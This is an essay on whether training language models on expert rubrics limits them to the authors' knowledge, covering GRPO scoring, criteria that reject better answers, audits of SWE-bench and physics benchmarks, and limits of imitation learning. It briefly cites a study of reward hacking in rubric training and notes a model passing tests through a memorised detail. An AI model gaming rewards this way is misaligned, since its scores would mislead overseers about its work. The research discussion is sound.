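# Whether training on expert rubrics caps a model at the rubric authors' own knowledge

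## How expert rubrics train a model, and what a cap would mean

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key, such as medical advice, legal analysis or business planning. Experts write a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain. A second model checks the trained model's answers against the rubric, and training makes the answers with high marks more likely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an overall impression of quality into separate items that different examiners can check in the same way.

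In mathematics and programming, a script can compare a final answer with the correct one or run a set of tests, so a model can find solutions that nobody on the training team knew. A rubric has no such independent check, because every mark is based on something an expert thought to write down. This raises the question of whether a model trained on rubrics can become better than the experts or only about as good.

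### From a prompt to an update

Training starts with prompts and criteria for grading the answers. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, 182 professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria per question and gave each criterion a whole-number weight between −10 and +10. The weight is positive if the criterion describes something a good answer has and negative if it describes a fault, such as discussing section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question. Scale AI, the company behind PRBench, has also trained a model on rubrics of this kind. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) used expert rubrics for physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics that average 18 criteria per prompt.

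The model being trained is called the policy, and is in effect a distribution over possible answers to a prompt. For each prompt, it generates a group of answers, often 8 or 16. Another language model, the verifier, checks whether each answer meets each criterion in the rubric. The policy receives only the prompt. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) treats the information that grounds the scores as privileged, meaning that the verifier has it during training but the policy never does.

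Some verifiers make many more mistakes than others. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several verifiers' judgments of medical answers with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed with the vote on 92.6% of criteria, while Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9%. In nearly all of its errors, Qwen3-30B-A3B passed an answer on a criterion it should have failed.

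A small medical rubric shows the arithmetic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The criteria below are shortened from a dataset that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues released with *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). GPT-4o, standing in for the expert, wrote them from a reference answer. Answers A to D are hypothetical.

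| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | +5 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | +5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | +4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shows the steps that lead to 780 mEq | +3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | +3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
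| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | +2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Gives the full amount with no warning about overcorrection | −1 | no | no | yes | no |
| **Weighted sum** | | 22 | 17 | 10 | 11 |

Answer B meets every item on the list except naming the expected dose. It might instead recommend a smaller first dose and a new blood test before any more. C recommends the full 780 mEq from the start, and D names the expected dose with no calculation.

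The weighted sum becomes a rubric score once it is divided by the best total available. In the form that *RuACT* (2026) uses, the score of answer $i$ is

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, e_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. The denominator here is 22, so the four scores are 1.00, 0.77, 0.45 and 0.50. An answer with enough faults can fall below zero. Mahmoud and colleagues use a variant that gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of all absolute weights, which keeps scores between 0 and 1. The choice matters less than it may seem. For any one prompt the two versions differ by a constant shift and a constant scale, and the next step removes both.

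That step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm in this work. It compares each answer with the others from the same prompt and computes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The four answers average 15 points, with a standard deviation of about 4.8, so the advantages are +1.44 for A, +0.41 for B, −1.03 for C and −0.83 for D. The update makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely. In the version that Rezaei and colleagues set out, GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probability of an answer, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference policy.

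Partial credit helps early in training, when few answers are good, because the policy can earn more reward by meeting one more criterion long before it can meet them all. Neither formula contains a term for similarity to an expert's answer, unlike behavior cloning, which trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated answers. A rubric can reward similarity only through the wording of its criteria.

### Results where models fall short of the criteria

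Training on expert rubrics clearly works when a model leaves many criteria unmet. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, June 2026) reports results for two Qwen3 models, using about 1,000 prompts that each had 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. The tasks involve dense instructions, such as a staff schedule with interlocking restrictions or a business document with a long list of requirements. The models were trained on about 900 of the prompts and tested on the rest. On the test prompts, the 4-billion-parameter model went from meeting 57.9% of the criteria to 73.4%, which is within half a point of the 235-billion-parameter model's 73.9% before this training. The larger model rose to 86.1%.

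Each figure comes from a single training run, and the same pool of experts wrote the training and the test criteria. The models also improved on AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark from Meta, by 8.4 points for the small model and 2.9 for the large one. The paper describes AdvancedIF as independently developed, but Surge AI, where the authors work, says it helped Meta build the benchmark. Surge AI also sells data of this kind, so the authors have a commercial stake in the result. Sacra's *Human Rubrics Boost RL 13%*, a note for investors, describes the business as turning expert judgment into a reusable reward function.

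None of this casts doubt on the gains, but they only show what training does while the model still fails some criteria. If failures were independent, a policy that meets 86.1% of criteria would meet all 19 criteria of the median prompt about 6% of the time. Failures tend to cluster, so the real share is probably higher, but most prompts still had unmet criteria, and an experiment under those conditions can hardly reveal a cap.

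### Where a cap could sit

The claim that a model cannot get past the experts is ambiguous, because experts perform at more than one level. The lowest is usually what they can produce unaided, such as the answer a physician would write in the time available. A model could exceed this level without knowing anything the physician does not, because a rubric can collect points that its authors would never fit into one answer, particularly if several people contributed. A model that reliably covers all of those points does better than a tired specialist.

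Experts can also recognise better answers than they can produce. A chess player often sees that a move was strong only after a better player has made it, and a doctor may read a treatment plan, check the reasoning and agree that it beats the usual one. If the cap were set by what experts can recognise, a model could improve well beyond the rubric authors' own answers, until even a patient expert could no longer tell a better answer from a worse one.

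The written height for a prompt is the point where an answer earns the maximum score on the rubric as written, however good or bad the rest of the answer is. It can be well below what the rubric writers could have produced themselves, if they wrote the rubric in a hurry, or somewhat above it. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the only criterion is that the answer should mention limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The paper counts this as a merit, but the rubric gives no credit for it. The added claim is in fact wrong, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a judge needs to know enough chemistry to recognize whether such an addition makes the answer better.

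So evidence that a trained model gives better answers than the experts would show that it isn't capped at what they can produce, but the model could still be capped at what they can recognise as good.

### No push up, or a push back down

A cap might work against further improvement in a policy, or it might just leave the policy unchanged. Suppose training goes well and all four answers to the bicarbonate question now score 22. Every advantage is then zero, so the prompt provides no further training signal. The same happens with individual criteria. If every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each score, whatever its weight, and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean.

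This is common. *RuACT* examined 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs while a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the dataset that contains the bicarbonate rubric. In 35.69% of the pairs, every sampled answer passed. A separate judge model, which scored answers to that dataset's questions on one criterion at a time, found some difference in quality in 71% of the cases where all had passed. This figure is rough because any difference counted and the judge was not a physician, but answers that all pass a criterion do seem to vary in quality. *RARE* (2026) followed the original criteria through three training runs and counted those on which all eight answers had at some point received full marks. This running count could only rise, but it rose faster late in training.

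In another 25.19% of the pairs in *RuACT*, every answer failed, so these pairs also gave no training signal. On 100 such pairs, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the share of answers that met it from 1.13% to 91.25%. This doesn't always mean the policy already had the knowledge, because some criteria, such as the one about 150 mEq, contain the answer, and a policy can meet those by copying.

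When training merely stops pushing the policy to improve on a prompt, the policy can still improve there. Habits it learned on other prompts may carry over, and they don't lower its score on this one.

It is worse when training pushes a better answer back down. Suppose answer B, with its smaller dose and repeated blood test, is in fact the better medicine. In the first group, B still had a positive advantage because C and D were poor. If training continues until the other three answers all score 22 while B stays at 17, B's advantage becomes −1.73 and the update makes B rarer. Giving the criterion B missed a weight of 1 instead of 5 would not help, because GRPO divides by the spread within the group and B's advantage would still be −1.73. A criterion that marks down an answer better than the rubric authors' own produces a false rejection. Such a criterion may do little damage early in training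 but a lot once the policy has learned to meet the other criteria.

Rezaei and colleagues have a mathematical result about the missing push. They treat true quality as a weighted sum over written and unwritten criteria, and compare the gradient that the rubric produces, $g_R$, with the one that true quality would produce, $g_U$:

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

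The first factor measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and $\|w_I\|_1$ is the total weight of the unwritten criteria. The bound shrinks as authors write down more of these criteria. But the result assumes that every written criterion is part of true quality and is weighted correctly, so it doesn't cover false rejections, which are caused by flaws in the written criteria.

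### The two readings

On the necessary-condition reading, criteria state what every good answer must do and leave the rest open. An answer about bicarbonate, for example, has to take account of the patient's weight, whoever writes it. Rubric authors need to know only the requirement, not the best answer, just as a referee can insist that a proof have no gaps without being able to find the proof. Many different answers can then earn full marks, including some that the authors could never have written, and the model reaches them through its own attempts and knowledge. At worst, such a rubric stops helping a strong model improve. Careful authors try to keep the range of acceptable answers wide. Akyürek and colleagues reserve the top weights for a "minimally viable" core without which an answer fails. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, criteria start from a real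 doctor's reply, and physicians then revise or remove those that fit that reply too closely, because several replies may be clinically appropriate.

On the target reading, rubric training is an indirect form of imitation, because the criteria describe the authors' own answer in pieces and pull the policy toward it. People seldom list requirements in the abstract. They picture or write a good answer, then list what is in it. Mehta and colleagues had their experts draft a reference answer first and write the rubric against it. The demand for 150 mEq over four hours likewise comes straight from one reference answer. The PRBench instructions call for a minimal core, but also for criteria that together cover every aspect of a perfect response, which leaves little room for a response better than the authors imagined. Each criterion excludes some alternatives, so 20 or 30 that look harmless individually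 may together leave little except paraphrases of what the author had in mind. Material that earns no marks also takes up space that could go to material that does.

Both readings predict that training will improve answers that are worse than the rubric authors' own, so the ComplexConstraints gains fit either. The readings differ on answers that are better than the authors' own. Training doesn't discourage such an answer if it meets every criterion, but if it fails one, the model will tend to give it less often as training continues. The bicarbonate rubric has one criterion that any sound answer would meet, using the patient's weight, and another that a sound answer could fail, settling on 150 mEq.

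## Checking whether a criterion would penalise a better answer

A criterion is a necessary condition only if every answer better than the authors' own meets it. The test applies to one criterion at a time, so most rubrics will have some criteria that pass and others that fail. In the bicarbonate rubric, the criterion for using the patient's weight passes, while the one for settling on 150 mEq fails.

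It helps to have a number for how badly a criterion fails. Write $q(y)$ for the true quality of an answer $y$, $y_0$ for the authors' own answer, and $c(y)=1$ if $y$ meets the criterion (or, for a negative criterion, avoids the fault). The false-rejection rate is

$$f_c = \Pr\big(c(y)=0 \;\big|\; q(y) > q(y_0)\big)$$

where $y$ is an answer sampled from the policy. In words, it is the share of the policy's better-than-author answers that the criterion marks down. For a necessary condition it is zero, whatever the policy.

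For other criteria, the rate also depends on the policy. A small model whose training data didn't cover a newer treatment loses no marks on a criterion that names the old one, while a stronger model might lose marks every time it gives its best answer. A rubric that worked well for last year's model can therefore hold back a stronger model trained on it this year.

Low error rates also add up over a long rubric. If each of 18 criteria wrongly failed 3% of the better answers, independently of the others, about 42% of the better answers would lose marks on at least one criterion.

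Nobody can directly measure how often a criterion penalises better answers, because that would take a reliable way of telling which answers are better, and anyone who had one would use it as the reward. But people can search for counterexamples, and one convincing counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for a good answer. Failing to find one proves much less, because the people searching may have the same blind spots as the rubric's authors.

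A criterion can be worth keeping even if a better answer fails it. Suppose a treatment plan is clearly better than the rubric authors' own but omits the warning signs that should send the patient back to hospital. It fails the criterion "lists the warning signs", so that criterion is not strictly necessary. But adding the warning signs would improve the plan further, so training a policy to add them does no harm. A criterion that specifies an older drug is different, because changing the plan to meet it would make the plan worse. So when a better answer fails a criterion, it is worth asking whether editing the answer to meet that criterion would improve it.

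### A procedure for sorting criteria

The first step is to identify the criterion's purpose by asking what would go wrong for the reader if an answer failed it. If the criterion is "names drug X", its author presumably wants the patient to get a treatment that works.

The next step is to look for a better answer that fails the criterion. The answer should be written out in full, because it's easy to feel vaguely that there might be alternatives to almost any criterion. Recent trials and guidelines are good sources, as are specialists who trained in another country. A strong model can also try to write the best possible answer that doesn't mention drug X.

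If the author finds a better answer that would have to get worse to meet the criterion, they reword the criterion to state its purpose, for example "recommends a treatment that current evidence supports". It is then worth checking that poor answers still fail the new wording.

A criterion's specificity doesn't determine whether it would penalise a better answer. Adrenaline is the standard first treatment for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, so a criterion that names it would probably pass the test today. A criterion such as "presents the explanation before stating the final answer" requires no specific fact, but it would penalise a better answer that gave the final answer first.

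*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this procedure for rubrics written by a language model. For each proposed criterion, a model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion but meets the rest of the rubric. It then makes the smallest edit that makes the answer meet the criterion, and a separate call to the model compares the two versions. If the edited version wins, that is some evidence that the criterion is necessary. A tie or a loss counts against it.

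One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, with a proposed criterion that the answer should check the options in at least two separate steps. An answer can just point out that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so they drop the criterion.

The model has to write the violating answer from scratch, because cutting whatever the criterion refers to from a compliant answer usually just damages it. In the prime number example, the cut leaves "Answer: (C)" with no reasoning, which makes the two-step criterion look essential. When Yang and colleagues kept only comparisons made by cutting, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 76.11% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 79.24% when they kept both kinds of comparison.

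They also found that the two models they tried were poor at spotting harmful criteria by reading them. They had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from public benchmarks, including HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better HealthBench rubric 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' text, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to fit them. Human experts may be better at spotting harmful criteria by reading, but the gap is a good reason to require written-out answers when checking a criterion.

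Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, in the automated version, the comparing model can misjudge answers whose quality it cannot verify, such as complex code. The search is also limited to better answers that the generating model can write. If the policy in training is stronger than that model, the check is least likely to try the policy's best answers.

Rewording also makes a criterion harder to check. Any verifier can check whether an answer names drug X, but to check whether current evidence supports a treatment, the verifier has to know the evidence. Gunjal and colleagues wanted to avoid this dependence, so they told the models that wrote their rubrics to make every item checkable by a non-expert with no outside sources. That makes marking more reliable, but it also encourages the models to write the answer into the criterion. With a verifier as lenient as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the broader wording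 might let through nearly any drug that an answer recommends with confidence. A compromise is to accept drug X or any alternative for which the answer gives trial evidence, provided the verifier can look that evidence up.

### Author-written checks that rejected correct work

Programming has the best-documented cases. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects, and the tests that decide whether a fix works come from a human programmer's original fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

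The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that enforced details of the original programmer's solution. In one problem, Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, ignored type hints when it drew diagrams. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, although the problem description never mentions it. Many valid fixes therefore fail before the tests run, just as the criterion "names drug X" can penalise a valid answer that names a different drug.

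In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the description had left out. One task described one bug in a function from SymPy, a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults, and three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. The audit still found faults in about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark even if every problem outside the audit is sound. Rubric authors who read through their own criteria once are unlikely to do better.

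OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework in question, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A check built on the author's solution favours a model that has memorised that solution over one that works out a different fix.

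The rejected fixes were correct, but nobody showed that they were better than the human ones, so strictly speaking these were not false rejections. But a test that fails a correct fix because of a function name will also fail a better fix for the same reason.

In theoretical physics, some of a model's answers have proved better than the experts' own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from specialists in the field. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them. The team had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but checking with the contributors revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. After the contributors corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to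 be right.

If those solutions had been criteria in a training run, the reward would have favoured the experts' mistakes, even though the experts could recognise the errors when asked to look again. A rubric records what its authors believed before they saw the policy's answers. Unless someone revises it, their ability to recognise a better answer can't affect the reward.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how common such errors are. For the study, physicists examined questions from six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on public sources, they looked at 152 questions for which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. They attributed 4 of these failures to the model and the other 148 to the question, the reference solution or the grader.

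For rubric design, it matters whether the error was in the grader or in the question and its reference solution. In one problem about the tension in a rope, the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$ and the model gave $P/(3\sqrt{6})$. The two are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit. No rewording of the criterion would have prevented that grader error. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter theory problems, Ansari and colleagues kept the same grader and corrected only the questions and solutions. They repaired 29 problems and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

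The audits mostly started from answers that had already failed, so these percentages estimate the share of rejections that were mistaken. None of them is a false-rejection rate, which is the share of good answers that are rejected, and they depend heavily on how strong the model is. If a check fails 10% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, fewer than 3% of its rejections are mistaken when the model gives good answers 20% of the time, but 68% are mistaken when it gives good answers 95% of the time. This probably helps explain why the physics figures are so extreme. A rubric author who samples rejected answers from a weak model and finds them all rightly rejected has therefore learned little about how well the rubric will work on a strong one.

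The audits also concern tasks where people can settle a dispute by running the code or redoing the calculation. In medicine or law, two specialists may keep disagreeing about which of two answers is better. False rejections are therefore harder to count in those fields, though there is no reason to think they are rarer.

### Criteria drawn from a reference answer

Some features of a reference answer belong to every good answer, and others come from its author's habits or training. Nobody can tell them apart from a single example, so a rubric drawn from one answer will contain both. Two good answers that recommend different drugs show that more than one drug is acceptable, and some methods for revising rubrics during training compare several strong answers for this reason.

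A reference answer also makes it easier to list what a response should include than what it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria rewarding the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed. An answer that takes a different approach is likely to lack some of the expected items.

The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* show how a criterion could penalise a better answer. Gunjal and colleagues gave GPT-4o (for medicine) or o3-mini (for science) a question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 weighted criteria. Their prompt describes the reference as "an ideal response but not necessarily exhaustive", to be used only as guidance. That allows for answers that add to the reference, but not for answers that disagree with it. The example criteria in the medical prompt are specific findings, such as identifying a particular kind of CT scan as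 the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter.

Some doubtful criteria don't come from the reference answer. One question in the science dataset asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that ethanol is the better solvent. The rubric has seven criteria, so o3-mini must have taken most of them from the question or from its own idea of a good answer. One of them, worth 4 of the 24 possible marks, requires an explanation of how immulcifiers change solubility. No such chemical term exists, and the question's author probably meant "emulsifiers". An answer that correctly points this out, and declines to invent an effect for the term, could lose a sixth of the marks.

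Rubrics based on a reference answer nevertheless trained better models. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others using the physicians' criteria.

| What the reward was based on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Synthetic rubrics, written with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 34.8% |
| Synthetic rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
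| Direct comparison with the reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Overall rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial. Their result shows that a reference answer adds useful information for a 7-billion-parameter model that still misses most of what physicians ask for. But it doesn't distinguish between the two readings, because HealthBench supplied both the clinician-approved answers and the physicians' test criteria. A rubric that trains the policy toward what physicians would say will therefore do well whether or not it also rejects better answers. The reference may also have helped partly because the rubric writer was weak. In a related comparison, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, more than half of the way from 32.0% to 35.9%.

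In another of their experiments, training only on the criteria labelled essential gave 34.9%, and training on all the criteria gave 37.2%. This 2.3-point difference doesn't measure the effect of keeping only necessary conditions, because "essential" in these rubrics means important to the rubric writer, which is not the same as necessary. In the bicarbonate rubric, the dose of about 150 mEq is labelled essential, with the top weight of 5, while using the patient's weight and blood values is labelled important, with a weight of 3. Training only on the essential criteria would keep the criterion most likely to reject a better answer and drop one of the least likely to.

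The extra criteria also give a weak model more ways to earn partial credit, and the physicians' test rewards many of the same things. So the result is a reason to keep criteria that improve an answer, even if they are not strictly necessary. It doesn't show what happens when you remove criteria that would make a better answer worse.

### What a preset list leaves out

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) proposes a demanding test for the lists of criteria that universities use to mark essays, designs and other open-ended work. Nobody should be able to find or create an undoubtedly outstanding piece of work that fails to excel on one of the criteria, or a piece that is strong on every criterion and yet not very good. A rubric can meet either requirement without meeting the other. The first is close to the necessity test, and the second tests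 whether the criteria are sufficient.

Sadler doubted that real lists of criteria would pass this check. In conversations with academics, Sadler found that a marker may judge a piece of work brilliant even though it isn't outstanding on every criterion. Sometimes the marker can name the quality that made the difference, and it isn't on the list. Under a strict scheme the marker then has to ignore that quality, because publishing a fixed list amounts to a promise that nothing else will count. Sadler shows that this can happen but gives no figures for how often it does.

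Sadler argues that longer lists don't solve this. Published lists for written work typically have 6 to 12 criteria. Sadler had collected more than 50 from such lists and still did not consider the collection complete. Some qualities that experienced markers recognise may also be impossible to put into words. On this view, adding criteria tightens the bound that Rezaei and colleagues proved but never fully closes the gap to true quality.

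Many university markers form an overall judgement first and then adjust the scores on individual criteria until the total agrees with it. Some of Sadler's colleagues felt uneasy about this, but it protects a brilliant answer that the criteria would penalise. Rubric training usually lacks this protection, since a verifier that checks criteria one by one and passes the results to a formula cannot adjust them to fit an overall judgement. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing a judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which did somewhat better overall than adding up the criteria. In principle, such a judge can rate an answer highly even if it omits the expected drug. But the judge was told to rate answers by how well they satisfied the rubric, so it is unclear how often this happened.

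### What happens to the better answer in training

A hypothetical rubric for a patient with a serious condition has three criteria: urgent referral to a specialist (weight 5), naming the standard drug (3) and listing the warning signs (2). In the first group of four answers, one is complete and conventional, one is just as complete but recommends a newer drug that is better, and two are poor. The last column shows the advantages after the author rewords the drug criterion to "recommends a treatment that current evidence supports", assuming that the verifier can judge this correctly.

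| Answer | Referral (5) | Standard drug (3) | Warning signs (2) | Score | Advantage | Advantage after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, standard drug | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 | +1.37 | +0.95 |
| Complete, newer drug | yes | no | yes | 0.7 | +0.34 | +0.95 |
| Referral only | yes | no | no | 0.5 | −0.34 | −0.51 |
| Warning signs only | no | no | yes | 0.2 | −1.37 | −1.39 |

With its original wording, the rubric already favours the standard drug by a factor of four at this stage. Training still makes the better answer more likely, as it did with answer B in the bicarbonate example, so anyone who watched only this stage would think the rubric was working.

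Once the policy has learned not to give poor answers, a typical group has three conventional answers scoring 1.0 and the newer-drug answer scoring 0.7. Although the newer-drug answer is better, its advantage falls to −1.73, the same as answer B's, while each conventional answer gets +0.58.

The push is stronger when the better answer is rare. If $k$ answers in a group of $G$ recommend the newer drug and the rest are conventional with full marks, each of the $k$ has an advantage of

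$$-\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

With one such answer in a group of 16, the group size that Gunjal and colleagues used, the advantage is −3.87. A new idea usually starts out as a rare answer, so the penalty is largest when the policy first produces it. If every answer in the group recommended the newer drug, all would score 0.7 and have an advantage of zero. But a single conventional answer among 16 would have an advantage of +3.87, so the policy is unlikely to keep recommending the newer drug.

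After the criterion is reworded, all four answers in the later group score 1.0 and every advantage is zero. Training on this group therefore no longer discourages the model from choosing the newer drug, but it doesn't encourage that choice either.

A theorem in Yang and colleagues makes it possible to follow this through to the end of an idealised training run. They assume that the trained policy always meets the whole rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original policy, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Under these assumptions, training simply deletes every answer that fails a criterion and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Let $b$ be the share of the original policy's answers that are better than the authors' own, $s$ the share that meets every criterion, and $f$ the false-rejection rate of the rubric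 as a whole. It follows that the share of better answers after training is

$$b' = \frac{b\,(1-f)}{s}$$

Suppose that at the start 5% of answers are better than the rubric authors' own and 20% meet every criterion. If the rubric rejects none of the better answers, training until every answer meets every criterion raises their share to 25%. If it rejects half of them, their share still rises, to 12.5%. If it rejects 80%, their share stays at 5%, and above that rate it falls. So a rubric with some target-like criteria can still increase the share of better answers, as long as it rejects them less often than it rejects answers in general. Real GRPO runs are noisier and stop before every answer meets every criterion, so these figures show the direction of the effect, not its size.

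Even with no false rejections, better answers become more common only because failing answers disappear. Among answers with full marks, merely sound ones outnumber better ones three to one both before training (15% against 5% of all answers) and after it (75% against 25%). The ratio stays the same because criteria that state only necessary conditions give better answers no more reward than answers that are just good enough.

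## Deciding which limits of imitation carry over to rubrics

The limits of imitation may not carry over to rubrics, because writing an answer and judging one are different skills. The argument for a cap often compares the two methods, since both pass on what experts know, and a model that copies experts tends to end up about as good as they are.

Meta's developers encountered this difference in 2023, when they trained the chat version of their language model Llama 2. At first, many of them preferred to train on answers written by annotators, since a full answer gives the model more information than a judgment about which of two answers is better. But annotators vary, and a model trained on their answers learns the bad ones along with the good. The developers concluded that such a model is limited by how well the most skilled annotators write. Comparisons were less affected by these problems.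 People are probably more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write their own, and they can recognise a better answer even if none of them could have written it. The developers hypothesised that this was why language models had begun to write better than annotators on some tasks.

Expert rubrics fall somewhere between the two. Their authors judge answers, but unlike annotators who compare two existing answers, they have to guess what a good answer would contain before the policy has produced one.

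### Why copying stops near the demonstrators

Behavior cloning makes the experts' answers more probable without measuring their quality. If an expert recommends an outdated drug, training makes the model more likely to recommend it too, even if the model would otherwise have recommended a better one. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most work on imitation assumes the experts are close to optimal. When they aren't, the methods reproduce their mistakes.

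Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a strict version of this limit. Suppose that $k$ experts are equally likely to answer any given question and that the learner has unlimited data. The cloned policy $\hat f$ then matches the average of the experts' answer distributions $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Expected quality $R$ is linear in those probabilities, so

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

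If three doctors give answers that average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in quality, a policy cloned from all three averages 0.6. It does better than the weakest doctor but can't beat the strongest.

Cloned policies can do worse than this in practice. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) cloned demonstrations of two simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On six of the nine tasks, the cloned policy scored below the demonstrations' average. When a task has many steps, one small mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are likely. On one game, the cloned policy beat the best demonstration, but its scores varied so widely between trials that this may have been luck.

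### How imitation can beat the best expert

The proof assumes that the policy samples answers with exactly the probabilities it has learned. Most systems can lower the sampling temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely answers. At a temperature near zero, the policy almost always gives its most likely answer, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Suppose every doctor picks the right drug 40% of the time and each of six wrong drugs 10% of the time. A policy cloned from these doctors is also right 40% of the time when it samples normally, but it is almost always right at a temperature near zero.

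Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. They didn't give the models the rules or the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. In one set of games against a chess engine, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players make reasonable moves until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

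A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, failed to beat them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the stronger players' games were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player isn't just a 2000 player who makes random errors. In common positions, moves did vary less in the datasets that included stronger players. But the three models also differed in other ways, and a small model given only a list of moves may have difficulty playing much better than 1500 on any data.

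A vote removes only mistakes that the experts don't share. It can also remove knowledge that only a few experts have. If one doctor in ten knows about a better drug, lowering the temperature makes the cloned policy less likely to recommend it. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

Imitation can also pool knowledge in ways other than voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two, and tests all three with simulated experts who write about a fictional world.

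| How the model beats its experts | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising: the experts' errors cancel out | Experts make different errors | With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered over 80% of queries correctly |
| Skill selection: the model learns each subject from those who know it | Experts write mostly about what they know | Nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts |
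| Skill generalization: the model combines facts from different experts | Training examples show how facts combine | 34% on questions that no single expert could answer, against 20% for simple statistical guessing |

A question of the last kind might ask for the capital of a person's home country, when one expert knows which country the person is from and another knows its capital. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step first.

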